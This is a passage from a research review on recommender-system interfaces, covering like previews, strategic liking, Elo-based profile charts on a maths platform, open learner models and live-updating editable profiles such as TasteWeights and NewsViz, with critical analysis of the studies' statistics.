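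In the delayed version, the list had changed once after five likes, twice after six and three times after nine. Participants who wanted new recommendations had to keep clicking, and one complained of never knowing how many clicks it would take. But a lack of response can't by itself explain the extra likes, because participants whose list never changed gave no more likes than those whose list updated instantly. Perhaps people click more only after seeing that clicking eventually changes the list. Some laboratory participants, however, felt that the delay made liking items not worth the effort.

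In the news reader, instant updates did not increase likes compared with a list that never changed. People in a 2015 experiment with film profiles gave more ratings when updates were immediate, but the researchers had asked them for ratings, whereas liking in the news reader was voluntary.

These extra likes are a problem for training a recommender, which usually treats a like as a sign that the user wants more of the same. If the 4.8 likes under instant updates all expressed real interest, and people with delayed updates gave just as many sincere likes, then between 36 and 44 percent of the likes in the delayed versions would be surplus. Some of the surplus might still reflect real interests that people would otherwise not have bothered to register. But when Schnabel and colleagues added together likes, long hovers over the like button and saved articles, the total was similar in every version.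 They concluded that the extra likes added little to what the system could have learned from what people opened and saved.

Another experiment found that people adjust their likes to what they believe the system does with them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player that chose songs at random and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The likes group rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. People who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more ratings than people who thought the study was about the general public's taste.

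The experiment shows that a person whose taste hasn't changed may produce quite different data depending on what they think a like is for. However, the music player had no impact display, and giving more ratings does not necessarily mean rating less honestly. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they tried to influence recommendations on services they used. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many of the same kind, much as the laboratory participant was wary of liking a hip hop song.

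A preview makes people think about how the list will change every time they consider liking something. It could reassure the hip hop listener that one like won't flood the list, which would encourage likes they might otherwise withhold. It could also encourage people to like an article only for the recommendations that follow. In both cases, the user is choosing between two lists as well as judging an article.

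This complicates a proposal in the 2020 paper to treat articles that people preview but don't like as negative examples. One laboratory participant described hovering to call up related articles and not clicking like when those were uninteresting. That choice reflects the participant's opinion of the related articles more than of the one under the mouse. In the four-slot example, someone might preview a like for the houseplant article, see that the packing checklist would disappear, and move the mouse away. It would be a mistake to record this as a dislike of houseplants, and safer to record that the user preferred the current list to the one in the preview.

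Data from previews could still be valuable if developers interpret it carefully. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) argued that a better interface can make a recommender more accurate by improving the feedback it learns from, in addition to any gains from a better algorithm.

### Distraction and disappearing articles

The three laboratory participants who did not choose the preview mostly objected to the effort of following frequent updates. One didn't want to see every change and had no time or capacity to keep track. Others found the preview distracting or said it took too much focus, including two who had also praised being able to peek. The preview opened whenever the mouse moved onto a like button, so people could open it by accident.

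Microsoft's *Pattern 16A* recommends showing people the consequences of an action beforehand when the stakes are high, when they can't easily undo the action, or when it affects an AI system's decisions. A warning's prominence should match the seriousness of the consequences, so a low-stakes warning shouldn't interrupt. Liking a news article is low-stakes, which suggests a less prominent preview, perhaps one that opens only on request. But several participants worried about likes because they saw no way to undo the effects. A reliable undo button might relieve some of that anxiety without changing the panel at every hover.

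Participants welcomed the articles highlighted in yellow, but most of those who distinguished additions from removals wanted to see only the additions. One participant looked first at the greyed-out articles, spent time reading what was about to disappear, felt some panic and would have preferred the articles to stay. Another found the presentation harsh and the grey text hard to read.

The setting probably made this worse. People had five minutes, a visible countdown and only four slots, so each removal looked like a lost opportunity. Some people are also uncomfortable with visible removal outside that task. Two of the people Li and colleagues interviewed about Chinese apps preferred to swipe past unwanted posts, because "Not interested" makes a post vanish immediately. One saw such posts as part of the real world, even though they were of no personal interest. The other worried that if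 many people marked a post, it might not reach those who needed it.

Schnabel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, highlighting only the additions and replacing the four slots with an endlessly scrolling list, so that lower-ranked articles move down out of view but stay in the list. In the example, liking C would then give a1 b1 c1 a2 b2 c2 and so on. The packing checklist, b2, would drop from fourth place to fifth and remain available. The longer list matters more here than the missing grey text, because with only four slots b2 would still disappear, and without the grey text the user would have to notice its absence unaided.

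People may also react differently to a summary of removals than to watching individual items disappear. In *PILOT*, where people wrote rules for their own social media feeds, the fullest version showed what proportion of the available posts those rules were hiding. Participants liked such overall summaries without reservation, and one said of the hidden share, "this is showing me what my feed actually is." They saw no countdown and had written the rules themselves, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, designers could use a summary like this instead of crossing out articles one by one.

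### Other previews, before and since

An earlier study, *Improving Controllability and Predictability of Interactive Recommendation Interfaces for Exploratory Search* (Kangasrääsiö, Głowacka and Kaski, 2015), tested a preview in a search engine for scientific literature. The system estimates what the user is looking for and displays this as keywords on a circular "radar", placing those it rates more relevant closer to the centre. Users correct the estimate by dragging a keyword. In the new version, the other keywords moved during the drag to show the effect of releasing it, and returning the keyword to its starting point cancelled the change.

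Computing the exact result for every position would have taken too long. The software therefore calculated only the two extremes and drew a straight line between them:

predicted relevance = low + s × (high − low)

Here s is the relevance the user gives the dragged keyword, from 0 for the lowest possible to 1 for the highest. "Low" and "high" are another keyword's relevance at those two extremes. If "sensors" would have a relevance of 0.2 with "robots" dragged to the edge and 0.8 with "robots" dragged to the centre, its predicted relevance is 0.5 when the user stops halfway. The preview is fast but approximate, unlike the one in the news reader.

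Twelve people each used the old and new versions, and the researchers excluded two who had struggled badly with a task. Seven of the remaining ten said that the preview helped, mainly by letting them predict the effects of their actions. But the questionnaire scores for the two versions were similar. The new version scored 64.5 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and the old one 62.8, a difference that was far from significant. Ratings of whether the recommender could be trusted were identical, at 3.3 out of 5. Ten people were too few to detect a moderate effect, and the new version also interpreted feedback differently, so the study can't isolate the preview's effect. Its results agree with those of the 2020 laboratory study in one respect, since most participants in both said they found a preview useful.

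Previews are harder to offer on phones, which have no mouse to hover with, but Schnabel and colleagues thought a tap or a firmer press could open them instead. Short-video apps are harder still, because a single video fills the screen and leaves no room for a list of upcoming ones. A written message would fit more easily. Tan, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations*, designed one that names the items a like will add to future recommendations and lets the user revoke the like. It mentions only additions, in line with what the laboratory participants wanted. But Tan and colleagues evaluated their method with simulated behaviour on existing data from the film site MovieLens and the review site Yelp, so their study does not show how people respond to such messages.

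No published experiment appears to have tested like previews on phones, or over weeks on any device. The closest longer-term evidence comes from *Beyond Centralization* (2026), which describes a 53-day trial of a recommender whose controls took effect immediately. Participants changed their settings 248 times and used a "don't recommend" option at least 79 times. One participant noticed better genres by the second session. People evidently kept using controls that responded at once, but the trial compared ranking methods, not ways of showing changes, so it can't establish whether they did so because the response was visible.

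Large platforms are moving towards instant updates. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that lets people ask for more or less of something in their own words. It confirms the request, reorders the feed in real time and can label posts with the request that brought them there. In experiments on live traffic, the system as a whole made feeds more relevant and improved users' sentiment. In the 2020 study's terms, this is an instant update with an acknowledgement, so users still see the result only after making the request.

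Even an accurate preview shows only the next list, and people may draw the wrong conclusion about the longer term. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tested a similar problem outside recommendation, asking participants to give feedback to an AI agent and then judge whether the resulting update had improved it. People were best at judging whether the agent had improved in the situation they had commented on when they compared its old and new behaviour in that situation. They were better at judging whether it had improved in general when they saw examples chosen to highlight the differences between the two versions. Previewing the effect of a like resembles the same-situation comparison. It can show the carbonara viewer which three baking videos would come next, but she would need examples from further ahead to see how a month of such likes would change her feed.

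## Charting how the user's input changes the system's estimate of them

A chart of the user's profile shows how an input changed the system's estimate of them. Users then have to work out what the change means for their next recommendations, which a preview or a highlighted list would show them without revealing the profile. Profiles stored as embeddings are hard to chart, but teaching software often keeps a much simpler profile, such as one number for a pupil's level in maths. Ooge and colleagues charted such a number in 2023, in what appears to be the only experiment that separates the effect of a profile chart from the effect of the slider that goes with it.

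### A rating for the pupil and one for each exercise

The experiment ran on Wiski, the maths platform that the team had used for its study of explanations a year earlier. Wiski now chose exercises with the Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. Each pupil has a rating, each exercise has one too, and the difference between them gives the probability P that the pupil will answer correctly:

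P = 1 / (1 + 10^((exercise rating − pupil rating) / 400))

If the two ratings are equal, P is 50 percent. If the exercise is 147 points below the pupil, P is 70 percent, and Wiski picked the exercises closest to this value because they are reasonably challenging. After each answer, the software updates the pupil's rating:

new rating = old rating + k × (result − P)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a surprising answer moves the user's rating further than an expected one. The exercise's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant k sets how much a single answer counts, and the researchers chose 160 to allow fairly large changes.

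Pupils picked their own starting level on a slider from novice to expert, which corresponded to ratings from 1000 to 2000. Teachers set the exercises' initial ratings on the same scale. After every two exercises, pupils with a steering control could use another slider to ask for easier or harder ones. This lowered or raised the rating in their profile by up to 10 percent, which changed their recommendations.

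The table follows a pupil who starts at 1500 and gets an exercise rated about 1353. In this example, each series has only one exercise, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the answer | 160 × 0.3 = +48 | 160 × −0.7 = −112 |
| Pupil's rating | 1548 | 1388 |
| Rating after moving the slider up 5 percent | about 1625 | about 1457 |
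| Next exercise (70 percent chance) | about 1478 | about 1310 |

In the left column, the slider adds 77 points, more than the right answer earned. In the right column, the pupil asks for harder work but gets an easier exercise than the last one, because the wrong answer subtracted more points than the slider added. Without a chart, this pupil could reasonably conclude that the slider is broken.

The formula also determines the shape of the rating chart over time. If a pupil's rating is accurate, seven answers in ten gain 48 points each and the other three lose 112 each, so the gains and losses cancel out. The line keeps climbing only if the rating started too low, the pupil is learning, or the pupil keeps pushing the slider up.

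### Who saw the chart

Ooge and colleagues contacted 30 secondary school teachers in Flanders, and four agreed to take part. All 76 invited pupils, aged 12 to 17, joined the study, and 71 completed the questionnaire. The researchers had randomly assigned the pupils to three groups: 22 of the 71 had no control over the recommendations, 25 had the slider, and 24 had the slider and a chart of its impact. The pupils solved three series of two exercises in a session designed to take less than 50 minutes, then answered 31 questions on a 7-point scale.

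After a pupil had finished a series of exercises and set the slider, a line chart showed how their level had changed, first through the exercises and then through the slider. Above the chart, a fixed explanation and a short description gave the same information in words. Eleven adolescents had tried drafts while thinking aloud, and they preferred the line chart to an animated bar chart.

For the pupil in the left column of the table, the chart would show a rise from 1500 to about 1625. It would not show the next exercise, or the one the pupil would have been given without moving the slider. To connect the rise to their exercises, pupils needed a sentence on the page where they picked a topic. It told everyone, including the group without a slider, that they would automatically get the two exercises that best suited their level.

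### What the chart added

The slider alone did not significantly change any measure. Adding the chart raised perceived transparency and trust. The table shows the differences between group averages in points on the 7-point scale. The original tests were one-sided, so the last column shows their p-values doubled to approximate two-sided tests.

| Measure | Slider over no control | Slider and chart over no control | Chart over slider alone | One-sided p for the chart | Two-sided p for the chart |
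|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency | 0.29 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Trust, single question | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Trust, multi-question score | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| Competence, benevolence and integrity together | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Benevolence | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.035 | 0.070 |
| Ease of revising preferences | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.650 |

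A one-sided test counts only differences in the expected direction, which here means higher scores from pupils with more features. This makes significance easier to reach, and it suits a feature that could not plausibly do harm. A chart that may show pupils their own decline could do harm, so two-sided tests are safer. Under two-sided tests, the chart's effect on transparency is still clear and its effect on the single trust question is just significant, but its effect on the multi-question score is not significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on that score, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.05 to 0.85 points. For transparency, it runs from about 0.25 to 1.2.

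The researchers also made many comparisons, though they limited these by comparing pairs of groups only on measures that seemed to differ across all three groups. They acknowledge that some false positives may remain. If the significance threshold is divided by six to account for the six measures in the table, only the chart's effect on transparency remains significant.

Another problem with the multi-question score is that perceived transparency makes up a third of it. Transparency rose by 0.74 points, which accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.40-point gain in "trust". The three beliefs account for another 0.13, so the intention to return must have risen by only about 0.06 points. Without transparency, the average of the other two components would have risen by about 0.23 points. The single question is a cruder measure, but it avoids this overlap and is therefore better evidence that the chart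 increased trust.

Ooge and colleagues attribute the improvement in pupils' beliefs to benevolence, since competence and integrity did not differ significantly between the groups. But pupils with the chart may have thought better of the platform in general. The three beliefs together averaged 0.40 higher with the chart than with the slider alone, and benevolence was 0.45 higher, so competence and integrity must also have been nearly 0.4 higher on average.

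### Why nobody felt more in control

Overall perceived control did not differ significantly between the groups, although two groups had a slider that could change their rating by 150 points or more in one move. The researchers attribute this to the broad statements, such as "I feel in control of telling Wiski what I want", which drew polarised answers. Two of the four statements were also negative ("I don't feel in control…"), which may have confused some 12-year-olds.

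The pupils' comments support this reading. Those with a slider knew about it, used it often and liked it, mainly because it kept them from getting stuck on exercises that were too hard or too easy. One was unsure whether Wiski had understood the request for slightly harder exercises, the kind of doubt a chart should settle.

The results for the narrower questions about revising preferences made more sense. Most of the gain came with the slider (0.33, one-sided p = 0.080), and the chart added only 0.10. Ooge and colleagues expected this, because the chart gives pupils no new way to correct the system. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that seeing an input's effect makes people feel more in control, which is one of the main reasons for building impact displays.

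A larger study suggests that the slider's null result on perceived control may not hold elsewhere. In *Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control*, Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of a recommender on the online course platform CourseMapper, with 184 participants. Depending on the version, people could edit their profile, adjust the algorithm or act on the recommendations themselves. The level of control significantly affected perceived control, and control over the profile had the strongest influence. The level of control did not significantly affect transparency or trust, which matches the 2023 finding that a steering control alone does little for either. Ain and colleagues varied the controls but not a display of their impact, so their study doesn't test the chart's effects.

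### Seeing one's steering or seeing one's level

The chart showed how both the pupil's exercise answers and the slider changed the rating. In the group with the chart, the average rating rose by 135 points over the session, with 98 points coming from answers and about 37 points net from the slider. Pupils may therefore have valued the chart mainly as a progress report.

Few pupils in that group commented on the chart, but those who did said it was useful to see their current level and how it had changed. Most pupils in the other two groups commented on a screenshot of it, and all but one of those who did would have liked to have it, for much the same reasons. The experiment had no group with a chart but no slider, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on steering. It also lacked a sham chart like the sham explanation in the team's 2022 study, so any professional-looking graph might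 have produced some of the gain.

Ooge and colleagues point out that most series ended with a higher rating, and they think this may be why pupils with the chart found the platform more benevolent. These pupils also gained more points from their answers than those with only the slider (98 compared with 60). That difference may be due to chance, but it meant they saw more progress, which perhaps gave them more reason to like Wiski. The experiment can't show whether a chart that mostly went down would have increased or reduced trust.

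### An explanation by another route

The gain in transparency is the firmest result and the most puzzling, because the chart doesn't show why any particular exercise was recommended. Ooge and colleagues looked at the three transparency questions separately and found that pupils mostly agreed that they understood why they got their exercises and that Wiski helped them understand this. But about half of the responses to the statement that Wiski explains why it recommends exercises were negative.

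The researchers argue from this that the chart worked as an indirect explanation. Pupils already knew the general rule that exercises match their level, and the chart showed them, three times in a session, how Wiski estimated that level and revised it. Together, these let pupils see why the exercises were suitable without a reason for each one. If this is right, designers may not need to explain a whole algorithm to ordinary users. A one-sentence account of the rule and a view of the algorithm's most important changing part could be enough.

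The slider may have helped in a similar way. Pupils who asked for harder work and then saw harder exercises were in effect testing the system, and Ooge and colleagues suggest that this could make the system more transparent even without a chart. The evidence is weak, since the slider's gain of 0.29 points has a two-sided p-value of about 0.14.

These findings concern what pupils said they understood. The example above would make a good question for testing their objective understanding. If a pupil answers wrongly and then moves the slider up 5 percent, will the next exercise be harder or easier than the last? A pupil who has learned only that "up means harder" will get this wrong, while one who has understood the chart may realise that the wrong answer lowers the difficulty by more than the slider raises it.

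Pupils with a slider seemed to think more about the system. When explaining why they trusted Wiski, they mentioned whether exercises suited their own level about twice as often as pupils without a slider, who talked more about the website's usefulness and design. Some pupils who thought about the algorithm doubted that a program could judge their maths as well as a teacher could. The chart also didn't make up for poor recommendations. Three pupils who had it were rather distrustful because the exercises seemed repetitive or didn't suit them.

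### Open learner models

Education research offers older evidence about the part of the chart that doesn't involve steering. Software that adapts to pupils keeps a learner model, a profile of their knowledge or skills. Guerra (2018) notes that systems typically hide it. An open learner model shows it to the pupil, and advocates hope this will make the system more transparent, let pupils comment on the estimate and help them plan their work. A review by Bodily, Kay and colleagues (2018), *Open learner models and learning analytics dashboards*, found that research on these models emphasised learners' control and their access to their own data.

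Some open learner models are only for viewing. In a 2020 study by Abdi and colleagues, which Ooge and colleagues cite, adding an open learner model increased understanding of the recommendations. This makes it more plausible that the Wiski chart would have raised transparency without a slider.

Other models let pupils object. *MetaCQ* (Wang and Huang, 2025) describes an e-textbook that initially rates the reader "Not Qualified" in every chapter. Readers take a practice test in a chat with ChatGPT and upload the conversation to update their level. If they disagree with the result, they can argue for another assessment and retake the test, but they can't change the level themselves. The 2023 version of Wiski did let pupils edit their rating directly.

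Users don't always want more control over the model. Ooge and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Mabbott and Bull, in which learners were less comfortable with full control over their learner model than with making suggestions. Ooge and colleagues also see a risk of abuse if ratings count towards a grade, because pupils could lower their level to get easy exercises or raise it to impress an inattentive teacher.

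Findings from education may not carry over to entertainment or shopping. Barria-Pineda makes the reverse point in *Exploring the Need for Transparency in Educational Recommender Systems*, arguing that research on transparency in online shopping is hard to apply to teaching, where the aim is learning and the user's level of knowledge is crucial. A rising maths rating is a sign of the pupil's progress, but the carbonara viewer has achieved nothing if her estimated interest in cooking goes from 20 to 26 percent. A chart of her tastes might still make the feed more transparent, but it probably wouldn't produce the part of the gain in trust that came from seeing progress.

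### From a record to a forecast

The team's next design showed the chart before pupils made their decision, making it what this report calls a preview. Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2025) developed the design through four small qualitative studies with 12 adolescents and 16 teachers, educational technology professionals and teaching experts, reported in *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*. Before starting a series, pupils set its difficulty with a slider. As they move it, a "what-if" chart shows the level they would reach by solving the series correctly.

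The slider changed too, and now adjusts the recommendation algorithm's difficulty setting instead of the pupil's estimated level. Pupils who feel underestimated can get harder exercises without changing that level. This would also solve one problem with the 2023 chart, since the level can now change only through the exercises.

Early drafts also had a "why" chart, which showed all the exercises on a topic as dots and highlighted the recommended ones near the pupil's level. All six adolescents who tried it found the dots unclear, at least at first. One thought they represented other pupils and wrongly concluded that the recommendations came from comparing classmates. Teachers thought pupils cared more about what they would gain from an exercise than about why the system had picked it, though several saw uses for the chart in their own work. The team dropped the chart from the pupils' version.

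Six younger pupils then tried the slider by itself, with the what-if chart, and with motivational messages. Five preferred the version with the chart, mostly because they could see their progress. The chart also corrected one pupil's mistaken belief that every correctly solved series raises a pupil by a whole level. This is a single case, but it is closer to evidence of objective understanding than anything in the 2023 questionnaire.

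The what-if chart shows only the best case, which can mislead. Under the 2023 formula, a right answer earns 48 points on an exercise with a 70 percent chance of success and 80 points on one with a 50 percent chance. A best-case chart would therefore make the harder exercise look more rewarding, even though an accurately rated pupil would gain nothing from either on average. Ooge and colleagues suggest adding the worst case and the expected change, and they warn that forecasts of great progress may stop motivating pupils who find that they can't achieve it.

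It is also unclear whether a chart that pupils call motivating changes what they practise. *Nudging Adolescents Towards Recommended Maths Exercises with Gameful Rewards* (Ooge, De Braekeleer and Verbert, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 154 adolescents in which game-like rewards led pupils to choose harder exercises, but labels showing the difficulty did not. The 2025 paper calls for large randomised experiments on the slider and the what-if chart. No such experiment appears to have been published, nor any repeat of the 2023 comparison.

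### When the line goes down

Comments about motivation made the 2023 team worry about pupils who would often see their level fall. One pupil, looking at the screenshot, wrote that it would be "pretty handy to see how bad you are at maths". The Elo formula adds to this concern because, at a 70 percent chance of success, a wrong answer lowers the rating by more than twice as much as a right answer raises it. Even a correctly rated pupil will see small rises and occasional larger drops.

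Pupils in another study described how they would respond to such drops. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (Borchers, Ooge and colleagues, 2025) interviewed six American middle school pupils about mock-ups of an app for practising equations. Bars showed the estimated probability that the pupil had mastered each skill, with 95 percent counting as mastery. Some versions also forecast how the bars would change in the worst case, the best case and the usual case, which was based on past performance.

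Four of the six pupils often made choices to avoid losing mastery. One feared dropping to "0 or something" after a bad assignment. Another expected to "never select that [skill] again" if the app predicted a decrease, because it "shows you suck at something". A pupil who acts on this fear will stop practising the skills that most need work, and the system will have no new answers to use to correct a low estimate.

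The forecasts also drew pupils towards skills they had almost mastered, where one more exercise might be enough. When pupils saw only their current levels, they tended to pick their weakest skills. Borchers and colleagues consider this shift desirable because it should bring quicker successes and more confidence, but it could equally lead pupils to leave their weakest skills until last. The interviews can't show whether the shift would help, because pupils were describing what they would do with a mock-up, and all six saw the designs in the same order.

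Pupils behaved more calmly in the 2023 experiment. A pupil who had dropped from 1500 to 1388 could have recovered the loss by moving the slider up about 8 percent, though the exercises would then probably have been too hard. Few did anything like this. After a bad series, pupils usually left their level unchanged or lowered it further. But they had only three series, and most pupils were doing well.

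Ooge and colleagues suggest showing changes in level rarely enough to spare pupils constant bad news but often enough for someone to step in when learning stalls. They propose alerts that advise a struggling pupil to ask the teacher for help and could also go to the teacher. Borchers and colleagues suggest offering pupils who fear a loss other exercises on which they can succeed. They also found a flaw in their own bars, which looked the same whether a pupil had failed at a skill repeatedly or had hardly tried it.

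## Recalculating recommendations while the user edits the profile

Some interfaces show the user's profile beside the recommendations and recalculate the list whenever the user adds, removes or reweights an item in the profile. Editing the profile lets users steer the recommender, and the updated list shows them the effect of their edits. Most studies test these two features together, so they can't show whether people benefit from making the edits or from seeing the effect.

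### Tracing a deleted film through the list

*TasteWeights* (Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2012) describes a music recommender with three columns. The left column lists the bands in the user's profile, each with a slider for its weight, and the right column lists the recommendations. The middle column shows what connects them, such as Facebook friends who like some of the same bands. Lines run from each band in the profile to the friends who also like it, and from those friends to the recommendations they contribute. As the user drags a band's slider, the weights of everything connected to that band change in real time.

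The part that uses friends is a form of collaborative filtering. It gives each friend a weight based on how much their taste overlaps with the user's. If every item counts equally, the formula amounts to:

similarity = items in common / (items in the user's profile × items in the friend's profile)

The score of a recommended item is the sum of the similarities of all the friends who like it.

The same calculation works when the items are films and the other users are strangers. Suppose a user's profile contains *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *Frozen*, but they watched *Frozen* only to please a niece. Ana likes *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *Arrival*. Ben likes *Alien*, *Frozen*, *Moana* and *Gravity*. Cleo likes *Frozen*, *Moana* and *Coco*.

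| | With *Frozen* | After deleting *Frozen* |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Ana | 2 / (3 × 3) = 0.22 | 2 / (2 × 3) = 0.33 |
| Similarity to Ben | 2 / (3 × 4) = 0.17 | 1 / (2 × 4) = 0.13 |
| Similarity to Cleo | 1 / (3 × 3) = 0.11 | 0 |
| Score of *Moana* (Ben and Cleo) | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Score of *Arrival* (Ana) | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Score of *Gravity* (Ben) | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Score of *Coco* (Cleo) | 0.11 | 0 |

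At first *Moana* tops the list. Clicking on it would show lines leading back through Ben and Cleo to *Frozen*, so the user can guess that *Frozen* is responsible and delete it. Cleo then has nothing in common with the user, so she and *Coco* both disappear, and *Arrival* moves to the top. But *Gravity* also loses a quarter of its score because Ben now counts for less, even though the user has said nothing against science fiction. This instability would be hard to explain without the lines.

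### Old film profiles, with and without live updates

Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015), in *Hypothetical Recommendation*, used a film version of the three-column interface to test what live updates add. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk and asked them to provide a film profile from a service such as Netflix or IMDb, hoping that it would be out of date. Participants rated an initial set of recommendations from one to five stars. They then added, deleted or re-rated as many films in their profile as they liked, and rated a final set of recommendations. One group saw new recommendations after every edit, while the other saw none while editing.

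Both groups could edit, so this comparison comes closer than other studies of editable profiles to isolating the effect of seeing the result of an edit. But the researchers attribute some of their findings to live updates and the visual explanation together, and they don't say whether people without live updates could still trace lines from their films to recommendations. If those people couldn't, the experiment tested the effect of the lines as well as the updates.

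Out of every ten edits, about six were new ratings for films already in the profile, three were additions and one was a deletion. Most of the new ratings were within one star of the old ones and did little to improve accuracy. People with live updates were 1.6 times as likely to add films, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.108).

The main result is that the perceived accuracy of the recommendations rose by 16 percent after editing with live updates (p = 0.075) but hardly changed without them. In the group with live updates, the measured error (the average gap between predicted and actual ratings) stayed the same on average. Schaffer and colleagues conclude that people overvalue their edits, but only when they can see the effects.

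The wording overstates the evidence for this. The increase is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the researchers report no direct test of whether perceived accuracy rose more in one group than in the other. They say they asked about perceptions after the final editing phase, yet they report "initial" scores, so it is unclear whether participants judged the first list before or after editing.

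Perceived and measured accuracy can also differ without anyone being mistaken. A system that correctly predicts three stars for every film on a list has an error of zero. One that predicts five stars for films that get four has an error of one star, but most people would prefer its list. Participants might therefore have noticed an improvement that didn't show up in the error measure. However, the average rating of the recommendations, across both groups, rose only from 3.88 to 3.93 stars, so any such improvement was probably small. Watching the list change may instead have made it seem more accurate, much as a sham slider that visibly changed a feed made some people feel more in control.

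### Why the result on deletions is fragile

Schaffer and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of edit changed the measured error. They limited this analysis to people whose first recommendations they describe as poor, 21 with live updates and 27 without. Additions reduced the error in both groups. Deletions reduced it only with live updates, by more than 4 percent each on average, the largest effect of any edit. The researchers think people spotted a bad recommendation, found the film in their profile that had led to it and removed that film, as the user did with *Frozen*.

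That explanation makes sense, but the 21 participants made so few deletions that a handful of people could have produced the result. The three kinds of edit together explained 45 percent of the variation in how much error changed with live updates (p = 0.016) and 6 percent without them (p = 0.68). The researchers report no direct test of whether deletions worked differently in the two groups.

The paper also contradicts itself about whose recommendations improved. It reports that error fell by 6.73 percent for people who started below the average error and rose by 1.14 percent for people who started above it. Lower error means better recommendations, so by these figures recommendations improved for the people who already had better ones. But in the next sentence the paper concludes that people with good initial recommendations could do little to improve them. The analysis of deletions has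 the same problem, since it is limited to people with below-average error, whom the paper describes as having had poor recommendations.

Perhaps the researchers meant below-average accuracy. In that case, accuracy improved for the people who started with poor predictions, but it would have improved for some of them anyway. Someone whose first ratings happened to be unusually far from the predictions will tend to be closer the second time, even if their edits achieved nothing.

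More than 300 people started the study, and the analysis covers 129, although the introduction mentions 49 participants and the two groups of 73 and 55 add up to 128. The researchers dropped many people for making too few edits or saying that their profile needed no updating. If live updates affected how long people kept editing, these exclusions would have made the two groups differ in more than what they saw. The results also apply only to people who have an outdated profile and are willing to work on it.

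Participants rated their trust in the recommender on a 100-point scale, but Schaffer and colleagues report no effect of live updates on trust. The study nevertheless has a reputation for showing one. Ain and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence that updating a profile improves trust regardless of accuracy, but the finding was about perceived accuracy. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison.

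An earlier test suggests that live updates can improve the list itself. Bostandjiev and colleagues had 32 people tune their music recommendations in three ways: with sliders for their own bands, with further sliders for friends and other sources, and with all the sliders plus a view of the changing recommendations. Participants then rated the resulting lists. The version with visible recommendations scored 7.54 on a measure that gives the most weight to the top of the list, compared with about 6.0 for the best automatic method (p = 0.027). The researchers don't report a test comparing it with the two versions that hid the recommendations. They also admit that the comparison with the automatic method was unfair, because people who could see the list could adjust the sliders until they liked it, although being able to do so is a good reason for users to want live updates.

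### Setting the sliders first, seeing the links later

*Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2012) tested parts of the same music recommender separately. The 267 participants were all American Facebook users. In the first stage, some adjusted the weights of bands they liked, some adjusted the weights of their friends, and some had no control. In the second, participants saw either a plain list of ten recommendations or the full graph, with lines linking their bands, their friends and the recommendations.

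This design separates having control from seeing where recommendations come from. It doesn't test the effect of seeing one's own edits change the recommendations, because participants finished adjusting the sliders before the recommendations appeared. The graph explained a finished list rather than showing how edits changed it.

Both the graph and the sliders made the recommender seem easier to understand. Control over friends raised ratings of understandability by 0.58 standard deviations (p = 0.004), and control over bands raised them by 0.39 (p = 0.063). People who understood the system better felt more in control, and people who felt more in control thought the recommendations were better. Perceived control and perceived quality predicted satisfaction. In total, the graph raised satisfaction by about 0.41 standard deviations (p = 0.001).

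The graph also had indirect effects. People who saw it spent about seven seconds longer looking at their recommendations and said they already knew more of the bands, perhaps because a friend's name reminded them where they had heard the music. Recognising bands made people feel more in control and think better of the recommendations, but it also made them less satisfied with the system, because those bands were not new to them. People who had used the sliders spent 11 to 23 seconds less on the recommendations afterwards, which cancelled part of the gain in understanding.

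Feeling in control did not reliably come with better recommendations. If anything, recommendations were slightly worse after people adjusted their bands (3.15 stars on average) than with no control (3.27). They averaged 3.38 stars after people adjusted their friends.

Knijnenburg and colleagues found that the benefits of the graph and the sliders were additive. They suggest that the best experience might come from adjusting weights directly in the graph, as the original TasteWeights allowed, but they left this for later work. They measured participants' general trust in other people, but not their trust in the recommender.

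### A treemap that makes room

The form of a live display can matter as well. *NewsViz* (Kunkel, Schwenger and Ziegler, 2020) lets people edit a news profile drawn as a treemap, a rectangle divided into cells. Each cell stands for a news category, such as politics, and contains smaller cells for individual news sources. A cell's area shows its share of a 100-article feed. Scrolling the mouse wheel over a cell enlarges or shrinks it, and the feed updates at every step. Each article has the colour of its cell, so users can see which part of the profile it belongs to.

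In a laboratory study, 32 people used the treemap and 31 used sliders that covered the same categories and sources, had the same colours and also updated the feed immediately. Perceived control averaged 4.08 out of 5 with the treemap and 3.45 with the sliders (p = 0.004), a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the study's six outcomes. Transparency, recommendation quality and satisfaction did not differ significantly, and the study did not measure trust.

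The likely reason is how each design shows that changing one category affects the others. If six categories start out equal, each supplies about 17 of the 100 articles. Doubling the weight of politics raises its share to about 29 articles and leaves the others with about 14 each. In the treemap, the neighbouring cells shrink. With sliders, the other five handles move by themselves, and Kunkel and colleagues suspect that this confused people.

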